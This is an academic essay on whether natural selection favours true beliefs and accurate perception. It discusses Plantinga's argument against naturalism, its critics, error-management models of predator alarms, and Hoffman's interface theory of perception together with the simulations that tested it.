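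She is right that restating the inference in the theory's own terms doesn't justify it. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because there is overwhelming evidence that imagining things doesn't make them true, and no such evidence against teleosemantics. A teleosemanticist could also reject the claim about colours. The theory implies that some property explains why we have colour vision, and that our experiences represent it. That property may be a way of reflecting light, quite unlike what people have in mind when they wonder whether tomatoes are really red. The drawback is that we may not be able to tell what our own experiences represent by looking inwards. A teleosemanticist could treat heaviness similarly, by saying that people perceive the weight correctly and then draw a false conclusion about the Moon.

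### Which theories allow perfect tracking without truth

What gives a state its content therefore determines whether it can track the world perfectly and still always be false. The last column of the table covers simple states that are useful, stable and caused in a regular way.

| What fixes a state's content | Can it be wrong occasionally? | Can it be wrong every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes it | No | No |
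| What it tracks when it helps the creature | Yes | No |
| What it had the function of tracking (teleosemantics) | Yes | Only until selection catches up with a change |
| The cause that the others depend on (Fodor) | Yes | Only if something that never occurs has the stronger connection |
| An agreement among users | Yes | Yes |
| What the experience is like | Yes | Yes |

The kitchen thermometer belongs in the row for agreement among users. The last row covers the phenomenal intentionality theory, which some philosophers prefer to tracking theories. If what it is like to see red determines what the experience represents, the way tomatoes reflect light cannot make the experience accurate.

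Tracking theories can allow a complex thought to represent something other than what it tracks. As Mendelovici notes, their supporters can say that only simple representations get their content from tracking, and that complex ones are built from these. Someone who thinks "a god is angry" whenever there is thunder, and at no other time, has a thought that tracks thunderstorms perfectly but is false every time if there are no gods. A teleosemanticist can accept this description as long as the thought is built from simpler representations, such as the ideas of a person and of anger.

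Perception is a harder case, because its basic states are the most likely to get their content directly from tracking. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution has given us perceptions that are useful but don't show the world as it is. If perception's basic states represent whatever natural selection favoured them for tracking, most of them must have been true at least some of the time, so his conclusion requires a different theory of content.

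## The argument that survival requires only reliability

Natural selection has shaped the nervous systems of frogs, plovers and people. These animals survive by doing the right thing often enough, and it isn't obvious that doing the right thing requires knowing anything. The argument that it doesn't runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection acts on an animal's inner states only through what they lead the animal to do.
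2. An animal's behaviour will suit its circumstances well enough if its inner states vary dependably with the conditions that matter and cause suitable acts.
3. Inner states can do this without being true beliefs, and without the animal having any grounds for them.
4. So selection gives no reason to expect that the animal knows anything.

"Reliability" here means only tracking, so the predator alarm described earlier counts as reliable even though most of its alarms are false.

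This conclusion is compatible with evolved creatures having knowledge. A coach who picks a basketball team by height has no reason to expect the players to speak French, but some of them may speak it well.

These premises aren't enough to establish even the weaker conclusion. According to the third premise, states can do the job without being true, but the conclusion is about what we should expect. Someone can get home by guessing correctly at every corner, but we expect a person who gets home every evening to know the way. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that states that aren't true would do the job about as often as true ones. The point about grounds matters only to internalists. Someone who agrees with Kornblith that animals can know things without grounds will ask only whether selection favours true beliefs that come from a reliable capacity.

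### Churchland, Stich and Plantinga

Many philosophers have thought that selection does favour true beliefs. In *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (2023), Nanay cites W. V. Quine's remark that creatures whose inductions always go wrong tend to die before they reproduce. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1987 that natural selection guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true.

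Patricia Churchland challenged this view the same year, in *Epistemology in the Age of Neuroscience*. She argued that a nervous system's main job is to move the body so that the animal can feed, escape, fight and reproduce. On her account, a better way of representing the world is an advantage only if it helps the animal do these things, so truth comes last. Her argument mainly supports the first two premises.

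Stephen Stich went further in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He pointed out that an animal that infers danger from very slight evidence will be wrong more often than one that waits for better evidence. Selection may still favour the first animal, because a missed danger can be fatal. If so, forming beliefs more accurately can make an animal less likely to survive.

Alvin Plantinga used similar ideas in 1993 to argue against naturalism, which he understands as the view that there is no God or anything like God. He argues that if naturalism is true and our minds evolved as current theory describes, the probability that the great majority of our beliefs are true is either low or impossible to estimate. Someone who accepts naturalism and evolution should therefore stop believing that our beliefs are mostly true. But anyone who gives up that belief has a reason to doubt all their beliefs,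 including naturalism and evolution, so it is irrational to accept both.

To estimate the probability, Plantinga considers several ways beliefs might relate to behaviour. Beliefs might have no connection with behaviour, or be side effects of whatever causes it. They might cause behaviour through their physical properties and not through their content. Their content might cause behaviour that is harmful. Finally, their content might cause adaptive behaviour and still be false. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who would like a tiger to eat him. Whenever Paul sees a tiger, he thinks that this one probably won't, and runs off to look for one that is more likely to. He survives because his false belief and his strange desire together make him run away from tigers.

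### Fitelson and Sober's reply

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that selection can act only on traits that occur. A machine gun would help a zebra survive, but no ancestral zebra had one. Plantinga shows that we can imagine beliefs like Paul's, but he gives no reason to think that our ancestors had any such beliefs.

They also discuss Churchland's point in a footnote that matters for the survival argument as a whole. Suppose that among sets of beliefs that cause adaptive behaviour, true ones are no more likely to evolve than false ones:

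P(evolves | adaptive and true) = P(evolves | adaptive and false).

True sets of beliefs may still be more likely to evolve than false ones overall. Similarly, a low barometer reading is good evidence of rain if we don't know that a storm is approaching, even though it may add nothing once we do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the sets that cause adaptive behaviour evolve and no others do. If 80% of true sets and 10% of false ones cause such behaviour, then 40% of true sets and 5% of false ones will evolve.

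The question is therefore whether true beliefs are more likely than false ones to cause adaptive behaviour. Paul's case gives little reason to doubt that they are. His odd beliefs about tigers keep him away from tigers, but he would need a different lucky combination of beliefs for each other danger, such as snakes, cliffs and rotten meat. Another of Plantinga's examples is harder to dismiss. Someone who takes every tree for a "witch-tree" may behave just like someone who takes it for a tree, and this reliable misrepresentation requires no luck. But the believer in witch-trees presumably also has many true beliefs about trees, such as their locations and heights.

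The step from the low probability to giving up R also seems weak. People who accept evolution and naturalism may have other reasons for trusting their minds. Fitelson and Sober compare drawing the seven of diamonds, which has a probability of 1 in 52. Someone who draws it from a pack they know is ordinary shouldn't start to doubt the pack. The step seems no stronger if the probability is impossible to estimate. Few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, but that gives them no reason to doubt it. *Conditional Probability and Defeat* (Merricks 2002) also attacks this step. Even if someone had to give up the claim that 90% of their beliefs are true, they might still reasonably think that half of them are.

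Plantinga had also given a preliminary argument that naturalistic evolution is probably false. Plantinga (2003) conceded in *Probability and defeaters* that this argument contained an error, but held that the error did not affect his main argument.

Fitelson and Sober don't show that R is probable. They think evolution may well have made people good at practical matters and much worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, defend science by arguing that people can use their everyday abilities to check scientific methods and find their own mistakes. This seems right, as long as those abilities are good enough.

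Another reply to Plantinga is that content and behaviour are less independent than he supposes. Law argues in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* (2012) that if there are conceptual links between what a belief means and what it leads someone to do, selection can favour true beliefs even if their content has no effect on behaviour. For example, if a state regularly makes an animal run from tigers and hide from them, these links might prevent that state from meaning that tigers are cuddly. Teleosemantics gives a similar result because it ties a state's content to whatever made the state useful. The probability of R therefore depends partly on which theory of content is right.

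### Two alarms compared

We can check Stich's claim with the predator alarm, which has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A predator is present on 5% of occasions in the animal's habitat. A stricter alarm might have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Suppose the animal runs whenever its alarm sounds and at no other time. Each flight does it 1 unit of harm, in energy and lost feeding, and staying put when a predator is near does it 100 units.

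| Per 1,000 occasions | First alarm | Stricter alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Predators detected | 47.5 | 30 |
| Predators missed | 2.5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 95 | 4.75 |
| Alarms that are true | 33% | 86% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.25% | 97.5% |
| Information carried | 0.13 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Cost of flights | 142.5 | 34.75 |
| Cost of missed predators | 250 | 2,000 |
| Total cost | 392.5 | 2,034.75 |

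The stricter alarm is right more often, but the animal loses about five times as much by using it, so selection would favour the less strict one. Selection would therefore make the alarm right less often without reducing the information it carries, which is about the same for both.

Information still matters. An animal would lose 1,000 by running on every occasion and 5,000 by never running, and it does far better than either by following the first alarm. Following the stricter alarm is worse than running every time, even though that alarm carries as much information as the first. When the stricter alarm is silent, there is still a 2% chance that a predator is near, and with these losses running is better whenever the chance is above 1%. The first alarm's silence lowers the chance to 0.3%, so the animal does better to stay and feed. An alarm can therefore carry a lot of information about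 predators without helping the animal decide whether to run.

The stricter alarm would do less harm overall if a missed predator were less harmful than about six flights. With the original harm values, it would also do less harm if predators were present on fewer than about 3 occasions in 1,000. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, makes the second point against the idea that selection favours whichever mechanism makes the less harmful kind of error, since less harmful errors can do more harm in total if they are much more frequent.

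The first of these alarms misses fewer predators and the second raises fewer false alarms, so each is better in one respect. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, show that selection can favour a way of forming beliefs that is less reliable in both respects. In their example, one frog believes only "that is a fly or a pellet" whenever either is present. This belief is always true, and the frog eats everything it applies to. A second frog tries to tell flies from pellets and sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose, as in one of their calculations, that flies are present on one-eighth of occasions and pellets on five-eighths, and that a frog gains 2 by eating a fly and loses 80 by eating a pellet. If the second frog is wrong about one object in five, it loses an average of 9.8 per occasion, while the first frog loses 49.75. Trying to tell flies from pellets gives the second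 frog some false beliefs, but it also keeps the frog from eating most of the pellets.

Wilkins and Griffiths would say that such cases still involve selection for truth, but under constraints. Accuracy uses energy, and no animal can avoid both kinds of error when its evidence is incomplete. They also think it is a mistake to contrast truth with fitness. Some frogs signal by waving a leg, and biologists can ask whether selection favoured this because it is quiet or because it works beside noisy streams. Neither reason is an alternative to fitness, because each would be a way of being fit. Similarly, getting things right may be how an animal's beliefs make it fit.

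They add that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, and that it is hard to see what an organ that uses so much could be for if not tracking truth. They are right that "fitness" is not an alternative explanation. But another explanation is that selection favoured inner states for varying with the right conditions, whether or not they were true, in which case even a brain full of witch-tree beliefs could aid survival enough to justify the oxygen it uses.

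### False alarms and false beliefs

The comparison of the alarms is about behaviour. To turn it into an argument about belief, Stich has to assume that whenever an animal runs, it believes there is a predator. But people often guard against events they don't believe will happen, as when they buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down.

Suppose that an animal estimates the risk of a predator perfectly. When the first alarm sounds, it puts the chance of a predator at one in three, so the expected harm from staying is about 33, compared with 1 from running. When the alarm is silent, the expected harm from staying is only 0.3. This animal would run on the same occasions as one that believed every alarm, but it would never have a false belief. Its caution comes from how much it wants to avoid predators.

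In 2001, Christopher Stephens, who called Stich's argument "better safe than sorry", examined creatures with separate beliefs and desires. He concluded that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances, but not all. Roche and Sober's frogs don't have separate desires, so they can act differently only if they believe something different.

McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, looked for cases in which selection has favoured false beliefs themselves. They define a belief roughly as a state in which an organism endorses something as actual. By this definition, an animal can run in case there is a predator without believing that there is one. They also exclude false beliefs that are only by-products of something useful. Some car mirrors, for example, make objects look farther away than they are, but drivers benefit from the wider view, not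 from the mistake. After considering many candidates, including delusions and religious beliefs, McKay and Dennett accept only positive illusions, such as people's unrealistically high opinions of themselves and their prospects.

This weakens Stich's argument that selection often favours false beliefs, but it leaves open whether cautious animals have true ones. McKay and Efferson note that biased beliefs can also lead an animal to avoid harmful errors, and can be adaptive insofar as they do. We may be unable to tell from an animal's behaviour whether it overestimates the danger or is just careful. A simple animal like a frog might not have beliefs at all, in which case Churchland's argument would apply to it equally well.

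### Representations that guide movement

Nanay accepts that selection doesn't favour reliable belief in general, but he argues that it does favour accuracy in the representations that directly guide action, which he calls "pragmatic" representations. He imagines an organism that can eat only apples. Whether it should treat every red, round object as an apple depends on how scarce apples are and how many poisonous mushrooms look like them. But to eat anything, it has to represent the object's location, size and weight.

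Nanay's argument uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between two kinds of reliability. Jamesian reliability corresponds to the alarm's hit rate, and Cartesian reliability to the share of its alarms that are true. An animal can usually increase one by accepting a decrease in the other. Nanay thinks location is different, because an animal has to represent every possible location correctly. If it nearly always represents an object as being where it is, whatever the location, it will rarely represent an object as being somewhere it isn't.

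This is true on average but needn't be true of each location. The first alarm usually responds correctly whether or not there is a predator, yet most of its alarms are false because predators are rare. Similarly, an animal that almost always finds food on its left might usually be wrong when it represents food as on its right.

A more basic difficulty is that behaviour can compensate for a consistent error. An animal might represent every apple as slightly closer than it is, but always reach slightly farther than that, so its hand would still arrive in the right place. Nanay could reply that the animal represents the real distance, but whether it does depends on the theory of content. He also describes pragmatic representations as very different from beliefs, so their accuracy would not be enough for knowledge on any theory that requires belief.

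### States that serve many purposes

Kim Sterelny suggested in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that selection has different effects on simple and complex minds. Spurrett explains in *The Natural History of Desire* that Sterelny starts with detection systems, which go directly from a cue to a response. A cockroach, for example, runs when it feels the gust of air from a striking toad. Other systems use several cues but still control one kind of behaviour. Reed warblers consider an egg's size, when it appeared and whether cuckoos have been nearby, but only to decide whether to reject the egg.

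A decoupled representation can lead to different acts depending on what else the animal has noticed, which makes it more like a belief. Sterelny conjectured that a bias towards less harmful errors is useful only when a state controls one kind of behaviour. Suppose an animal uses the same state to decide when to run and whether to abandon its nest. Running needlessly does little harm, but abandoning a nest needlessly might lose the animal a year's young. No single bias suits both decisions, so selection should favour accuracy.

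Autzen tested this with a mathematical model. He counts one mechanism as more reliable than another if it makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other. In his model of decoupled states, detecting more of the predators raises an animal's expected fitness if everything else stays the same, so selection favours the more reliable mechanism. Accuracy would make no difference in some cases, such as if the animal's state had no effect on how likely it was to take each action.

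Autzen calls this a partial vindication of Sterelny. But the same result holds for states that control a single behaviour, and in his model, selection for reliability weakens as the link to behaviour loosens. His definition also can't rank the two predator alarms, since each makes fewer errors of one kind. Sterelny's conjecture was about this sort of trade-off between errors, so it still seems largely untested.

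The model also assumes that a certain state represents a predator, and counts the state as an error when there isn't one. It therefore can't be used to test whether selection favours true contents over contents that are always false but equally well correlated with the world. Decoupling may give true contents an advantage here too. Someone who believes in witch-trees loses nothing by the mistake if they only walk around them. But if they also believe that witches punish anyone who cuts wood, they will go without a fire. The more a belief combines with other beliefs, the more chances there are for a false one to do harm. This is a reason to expect selection to favour truth more strongly in people than in frogs.

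### What knowledge adds to true belief

Even if selection favours true beliefs, it may not favour knowledge, because a true belief that is only lucky may be just as useful. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that someone with a true belief about which road goes to Larissa will get there just as well as someone who knows. Philosophers call a modern version of this the swamping problem. If a belief is true, it is hard to see what it gains from having come from a reliable process, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Similarly, a beautiful chair is no more beautiful for having come from a workshop that usually makes beautiful chairs.

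Roush answers in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival* that a true belief is more useful if the believer would also respond correctly when things change. She defends a version of Nozick's theory of knowledge that replaces his "if" conditions with probabilities. To know a proposition, a person must be likely to believe it if it is true and likely not to believe it if it is false. In the predator alarm example, these conditions correspond to a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate.

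To show what this adds, she describes a game that a person plays repeatedly against nature. In each round a proposition p is either true or false, and the person either believes it or doesn't. When p is true, the payoff is 2 for believing it and −3 for not believing it. When p is false, the payoff is −1 for believing it and 3 for not believing it. The table adds up the payoffs for one round of each kind.

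| Strategy | When p is true | When p is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe p only when it is true (tracking) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Always believe p | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Never believe p | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Believe p only when it is false | −3 | −1 | −4 |

Roush's table of totals has slightly different figures, but tracking wins there too. No other strategy does better in either kind of round, so tracking wins however often p is true. Roush concludes that tracking is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this game, meaning that once it is widespread, no single rare alternative can displace it. A strategy here is a way of responding and doesn't require thought.

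This gives Roush a solution to the swamping problem. Two travellers may both have a true belief about which road goes to Larissa, but only one may be able to resist a bad argument that it goes elsewhere, or notice that roadworks have diverted it. She says this traveller is prepared, and that preparedness is valuable even before anyone needs it. She thinks process reliabilists can't say the same, because how a belief began doesn't determine how it will respond to later changes. They could reply that someone who found the road by a reliable process can usually use that process again. But this would make the continuing ability valuable, rather than how the belief began.

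The game doesn't count against the third premise of the survival argument, because Roush assumes from the start that true beliefs are beneficial. She asks what knowledge adds when they are, and she accepts that sometimes they aren't. For example, pioneers who can survive only as members of a group may do better to share its false metaphysical beliefs. The payoffs must also stay the same over time. If advertising convinces voters of falsehoods about a policy, a politician may gain nothing by acting on the policy's real effects.

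She also assumes that nature sends a different signal when p is true than when it is false. If signals are imperfect, an animal that tracks the world can do worse than one that doesn't. Suppose that an animal loses 1,000 instead of 100 when it fails to run from a predator. It is still best to run when there is a predator and to stay when there isn't. But an animal that relies on the first alarm will now lose 2,642.5 per 1,000 occasions, while one that runs every time will still lose only 1,000. Selection would favour the second animal, even though the first tracks predators quite well.

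When tracking is the winning strategy, it needn't involve belief. If we replace "believes that a predator is near" with "runs", the payoffs can stay the same, in which case the same strategy wins. Roush herself allows that animals may track things through states more primitive than belief.

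## Evolutionary models that set useful perception against accurate perception

In Roush's game, true beliefs are beneficial because she sets the payoffs that way. Donald Hoffman and his colleagues have built models that leave open whether accuracy is beneficial. In these models, different ways of perceiving compete for resources, and those that earn more leave more descendants. Hoffman's group reports that perceptions tuned to usefulness drive accurate ones to extinction. Other researchers have changed a few features of the models and found the opposite, so it matters which features resemble the lives of real animals.

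### Perception as a desktop

Hoffman's *The Interface Theory of Perception* compares perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a text file may be green, rectangular and in the middle of the screen, but the file has no colour and isn't in the middle of the computer. The icon is useful because it hides the transistors and voltages and lets the user open or delete the file. Hoffman argues that snakes and apples as we perceive them are icons of this kind, and that space and time are the desktop on which they appear. He accepts that something exists when nobody is looking, but denies that it is a snake or resembles one.

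On this view, all perception would be reliable misrepresentation. Hoffman concludes that DNA does not exist when nobody perceives it, and that brain activity causes none of our behaviour.

His argument starts from fitness functions, which give the payoff an animal gets from a thing. The payoff depends on the animal and what it is doing as well as on the thing. Raw beef helps a hungry cheetah looking for food, but not a well-fed cheetah looking for a mate, or a cow. Payoffs also often do not rise steadily with the amount of a thing. An animal can die of thirst with too little water or drown in too much. If perception served only to guide action towards high payoffs, these two different amounts might as well look the same.

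### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a manuscript that Hoffman co-wrote, turn this idea into a theorem. They suppose that the world can be in various states, each with a probability and a payoff. The animal has a limited set of percepts, and a fixed map determines which percept each state causes. Since several states can cause the same percept, the animal can't be sure which state it is facing, but Bayes's rule gives the probability of each. The animal also knows the payoffs. It perceives several territories and has to choose one, using one of two strategies:

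- "Truth" finds the single most probable state for each percept and chooses the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
- "Fitness-only" averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused each percept, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

Suppose there are two percepts, and three different states could have caused each.

| | Most probable state | Second state | Third state | Expected payoff |
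|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, for either percept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
| Payoff, percept 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Payoff, percept 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |

An agent using the Truth strategy compares 6 with 4 and picks percept 1, which is worth only 3.0 on average. An agent using the Fitness-only strategy picks percept 2 and gets 4.6. In the manuscript's own example, which has three kinds of food and two percepts, the Truth agent gets 5 and the Fitness-only agent gets 6.6.

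The theorem is about how often this sort of thing happens. If there are n percepts, then over all possible payoff functions and probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(n − 3) / (n − 1).

One strategy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well against either kind of opponent and better against at least one. A strictly dominant strategy eventually takes over a large population. The lower bound on the probability that a fitness-only strategy strictly dominates a truth strategy is zero for three percepts, one third for four, 78% for ten and 98% for a hundred.

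To prove this, Prakash and colleagues point out that the highest average payoff can't be lower than the average payoff of Truth's choice. They think dominance can fail only when both strategies have the same favourite territory. There are n ways for the favourites to coincide and n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing territories, so they put the probability that the favourites coincide at 2/(n − 1) and subtract it from 1.

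This count is strange, because the n(n − 1)/2 pairs are all pairs of different territories, so in none of them do the favourites coincide. If each strategy were independently equally likely to favour any territory, the favourites would coincide with probability 1/n, which is smaller than 2/(n − 1), so the bound would still hold.

A more serious problem is that the two favourites are not independent, because the payoff of the most probable state is part of the average that Fitness-only calculates. If each percept covers a range of similar states, and similar states have similar payoffs, the most probable state will usually have a payoff close to the average, so the strategies will often agree. If only one state can cause each percept, they always agree, however many percepts there are. The proof avoids this by allowing payoffs to vary arbitrarily from one state to the next. A result about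 all possible payoff functions is therefore weak evidence about the ones that animals face.

### What the losing strategy does wrong

The two strategies have the same percepts and the same map from states to percepts, so the theorem compares two ways of choosing rather than accurate and inaccurate perception.

In the example, the Truth strategy acts as if the most probable state were certain, although that state has only a 40% chance of being the actual one. Someone who thinks a mushroom is probably edible, and eats it as if there were no doubt, makes the same mistake. They go wrong by ignoring their uncertainty, not by caring too much about the truth.

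Fitness-only takes account of the probability of every state, so as described it uses more information about the world than Truth does. An animal might not need that information, because natural selection could give it a preference for percept 2 even if nothing in the animal represented the six states. This supports the argument that survival requires only tracking. But an animal that represented all the probabilities correctly could choose just as well, so accuracy is not a disadvantage in this example.

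Sharper senses would even be an advantage. Suppose an animal could tell all six states apart, and the two territories' states were independent. It would take the first territory when it was worth 6, which is 40% of the time, and otherwise take the second, which is worth 4.6 on average. It would earn 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4.6 = 5.16, more than either strategy in the theorem.

Prakash and colleagues have the losing strategy choose the most probable state of the world because many vision scientists think that the visual system works out which scene most probably caused an image. Choosing the most probable state also gives the best chance of being right. The journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), presents the theorem as showing what follows if perception infers states of the objective world. The theorem counts against a visual system that settles on one scene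 and discards the other possibilities before the animal considers payoffs. Hoffman draws a much larger conclusion, that space, time and shape are the wrong terms for describing reality, but nothing in the theorem distinguishes a world that contains snakes from one that doesn't.

The manuscript also claims that the theorem covers payoffs that change over time, since both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. But an animal with only a built-in preference for percept 2 couldn't adjust if the payoffs changed, because it would need to know how probable the different states were to work out the new averages. So the version of Fitness-only that needs no picture of the world adapts worst to changing payoffs.

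### Hoffman's replies to his critics

Critics ask why Hoffman doesn't pick up a rattlesnake if it is only an icon. He replies that he wouldn't carelessly drag the icon of an important file to the bin either. We have to take icons seriously because mishandling them can have bad consequences, but we needn't take them literally. This is a good answer, and the cook with the faulty thermometer could say the same about its readings.

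Another objection is that everyone who looks sees the snake. Hoffman answers that members of one species construct similar icons, just as everyone sees a three-dimensional cube in the Necker cube, a flat line drawing. He is right that agreement doesn't guarantee truth. But we know the drawing is flat because we can touch the paper or look at it from the side. Perception can correct this error, so the example gives little support to the idea that some errors are permanently beyond its reach.

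Scientific successes, such as landing a spacecraft on Mars with great precision, are harder to explain away. Hoffman appeals to another of his group's theorems, the "Invention of Symmetry" theorem. It states that creatures could perceive three-dimensional space, and act in it with perfectly predictable results, whatever reality was like, as long as reality had enough different states. This shows that successful science is compatible with his theory, but not that the theory is likely. Plantinga's story about Paul and the tigers had the same weakness. A critic can still say that a successful landing on Mars is much less surprising if Mars exists.

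The last objection is that Hoffman uses evolution to refute evolution, because biologists' theory is about organisms and DNA. He replies that he needs only its abstract core of variation, selection and retention, which could apply to things that aren't in space. This avoids a contradiction, but biologists' evidence that selection shaped perception comes from observing animals, fossils and genes. If nothing real resembles these, we need another reason to think that the abstract core applies to us. Hoffman could say that the icons still vary with whatever they hide, but then we could learn something from perception about how reality is organised.

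### Bananas and bark beetles

Hoffman's group had earlier run simulations that, unlike the theorem, compare different ways of perceiving. Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reconstructs their model. In this model, an animal can detect some feature of each resource, such as a banana's colour, with a value between 0 and 1. The animal sorts these values into four signals with a fixed ranking. It then chooses the resource with the highest signal from the three on offer, breaking ties at random.

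A perceptual strategy preserves order if a higher signal always means a higher value. Hoffman's group counts such strategies as veridical, and Martínez calls the rest interface strategies. If riper bananas were always better, the best strategy would preserve order and have an average payoff of 0.7362. But yellow bananas are better than green or black ones. With a bell-shaped payoff that peaks at a ripeness of 0.5, the best order-preserving strategy averages only 0.4791, while the best interface strategy averages 0.6747.

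The winner uses its top signal for a narrow band of values around the peak and each lower signal for two bands, one on either side. The order-preserving animal has to use its top signal for the best bananas and all the blacker ones, so it will choose a banana with a value of 1, which is worth nothing, over one with a value of 0.3, which is worth 0.41.

Much of the loss again comes from how the animal chooses. If it divides the values at 0.34, 0.61 and 0.72, its signals still preserve order. If it then likes the second band best, followed by the third, the first and the fourth, it earns about 0.65, nearly as much as the interface animal. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* makes the related criticism that the original simulations confuse perception with behaviour, because what a simulated organism sees determines what it does.

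Martínez's own model weakens this connection. Some bark beetles choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In the model, a beetle sorts smells into four signals and separately sees whether the bark is dark or light. The payoff peaks at a smell value of 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light ones. Dark and light trees are equally common.

| How the beetle sorts smells | Average payoff |
|---|---|
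| Interface strategy tuned to light trees only | 0.3952 |
| Interface strategy tuned to both kinds at once | 0.4382 |
| Order-preserving strategy | 0.6610 |

The order-preserving beetle takes the lowest signal when the bark is dark and the highest when it is light. Martínez argues that smell alone can't show how good a tree is, so the most useful signal shows what the smell is and lets the beetle combine it with the bark colour. This is a simple case of a decoupled representation. The advantage disappears if the two peaks are less than about 0.15 apart, since the same smells are then good on both kinds of tree.

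This comparison is unfair in the other direction, because the interface beetles respond to each signal the same way whatever the bark colour. Suppose a beetle uses its top signal for smells between 0.7 and 0.9, the next for smells from 0.6 to 0.7 and above 0.9, the third for 0.48 to 0.6, and the lowest for everything below that. These signals don't preserve order, but if the beetle takes the top signal on light trees and the lowest on dark ones, it earns about 0.63. Most of the order-preserving beetle's lead therefore comes from its flexible behaviour. A fair test has to let every animal make the best use of what it perceives.

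### One way of seeing for many goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, ran a test of this kind. They imagine a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools. To choose where to lay, the frog doesn't need to tell very salty pools from very fresh ones, because its eggs will die in both. But if it also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, it will often go hungry unless it can tell the two apart.

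In the simulations there are 11 resources in a fixed order, and each agent sees every resource as either red or green. Berke and colleagues call a strategy veridical if the colour changes at most once along the order, as when resources 1 to 5 look red and 6 to 11 look green. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible strategies are veridical. Each agent knows the current payoffs, works out which colour is worth more on average, and picks a resource of that colour.

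With a single task, an interface strategy can have an advantage, however the agent makes its choices. For example, the payoffs for the 11 resources, in order from the lowest resource to the highest, might be 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. An interface agent that sees the middle five as green and the rest as red can choose between average payoffs of 17.6 and 4. For a veridical agent that sees the colour change after the fifth resource, the averages are 9.2 and 11, so colour is almost useless. The veridical agent does worse because it has only two percepts. With three, it could see low, middle and high resources differently and do as well as the interface agent.

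Berke and colleagues varied the number of payoff functions the agents faced, and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that had random strategies. In every generation, each agent made 100 choices and then left offspring in proportion to what it had earned, with occasional mutations.

| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which a veridical strategy became the most common |
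|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

When veridical strategies won with one payoff function, it was mostly because the best resources happened to lie towards one end. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of the agents in the final generation divided the resources almost exactly in half.

This can matter even for an animal with few goals. In a second set of simulations, the agents had two tasks. Veridical strategies won every time when the two payoff functions overlapped by about 10%, and 91% of the time when they overlapped by about half. When the functions were almost identical, veridical strategies won about 10% of the time.

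These results depend on perception staying the same when the goal changes. The agents can act differently for different tasks, but each resource has to look the same. If perception could change too, a frog might have one interface for laying eggs and another for finding food, and neither would need to preserve order. Berke and colleagues support the condition with visual illusions, such as two equal lines that still look unequal after someone measures them. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how much goals affect perception, and they present their argument as conditional on this assumption.

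They also acknowledge that the result holds only if similar resources have similar payoffs, and that an animal able to perceive more dimensions than it has tasks could devote a separate interface to each task. They still conclude that people, who have a vast number of goals, see the world as it is. That is a big step from a model whose agents can only tell the lower half of a scale from the upper half.

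Another criticism, made by Angelucci, Fano and colleagues in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, is that Hoffman's model leaves out changes in the environment. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, also cite Mattes (2026) on environmental change, and report that Mattes reused the code and data from Berke's simulations. Environmental change could have much the same effect as a variety of goals, because an interface that suits one set of payoffs may hide differences that matter when the payoffs change.

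### Which distinctions are worth keeping

Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh had raised the question of multiple tasks in 2012. They saw no principled reason why serving more fitness functions should make perception more accurate, but said that the question would stay open until someone had built detailed models. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint from March 2026, offers a general proof. An animal again has one fixed set of percepts for all its tasks, and it uses them to estimate payoffs. Treating two states as the same has a cost that depends on how common they are and on

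σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average, over all tasks, of (payoff of w₁ − payoff of w₂)².

If this is zero, the animal loses nothing on any task by confusing the states. If it is greater than zero, confusing them makes its estimates worse.

Suppose very salty and very fresh pools are both worth 0 to the frog for laying eggs. If it does nothing else, σ² is zero. Now suppose it spends half its time looking for larvae, for which fresh pools are worth 10 and salty ones 0. Then σ² is (0 + 100)/2 = 50, and selection will favour frogs that can tell the pools apart, if they have enough percepts to do so. Dalla Riva calls perception "ecologically veridical" if it keeps every distinction that matters to at least one task. Hoffman's result is then the special case in which there is only one task.

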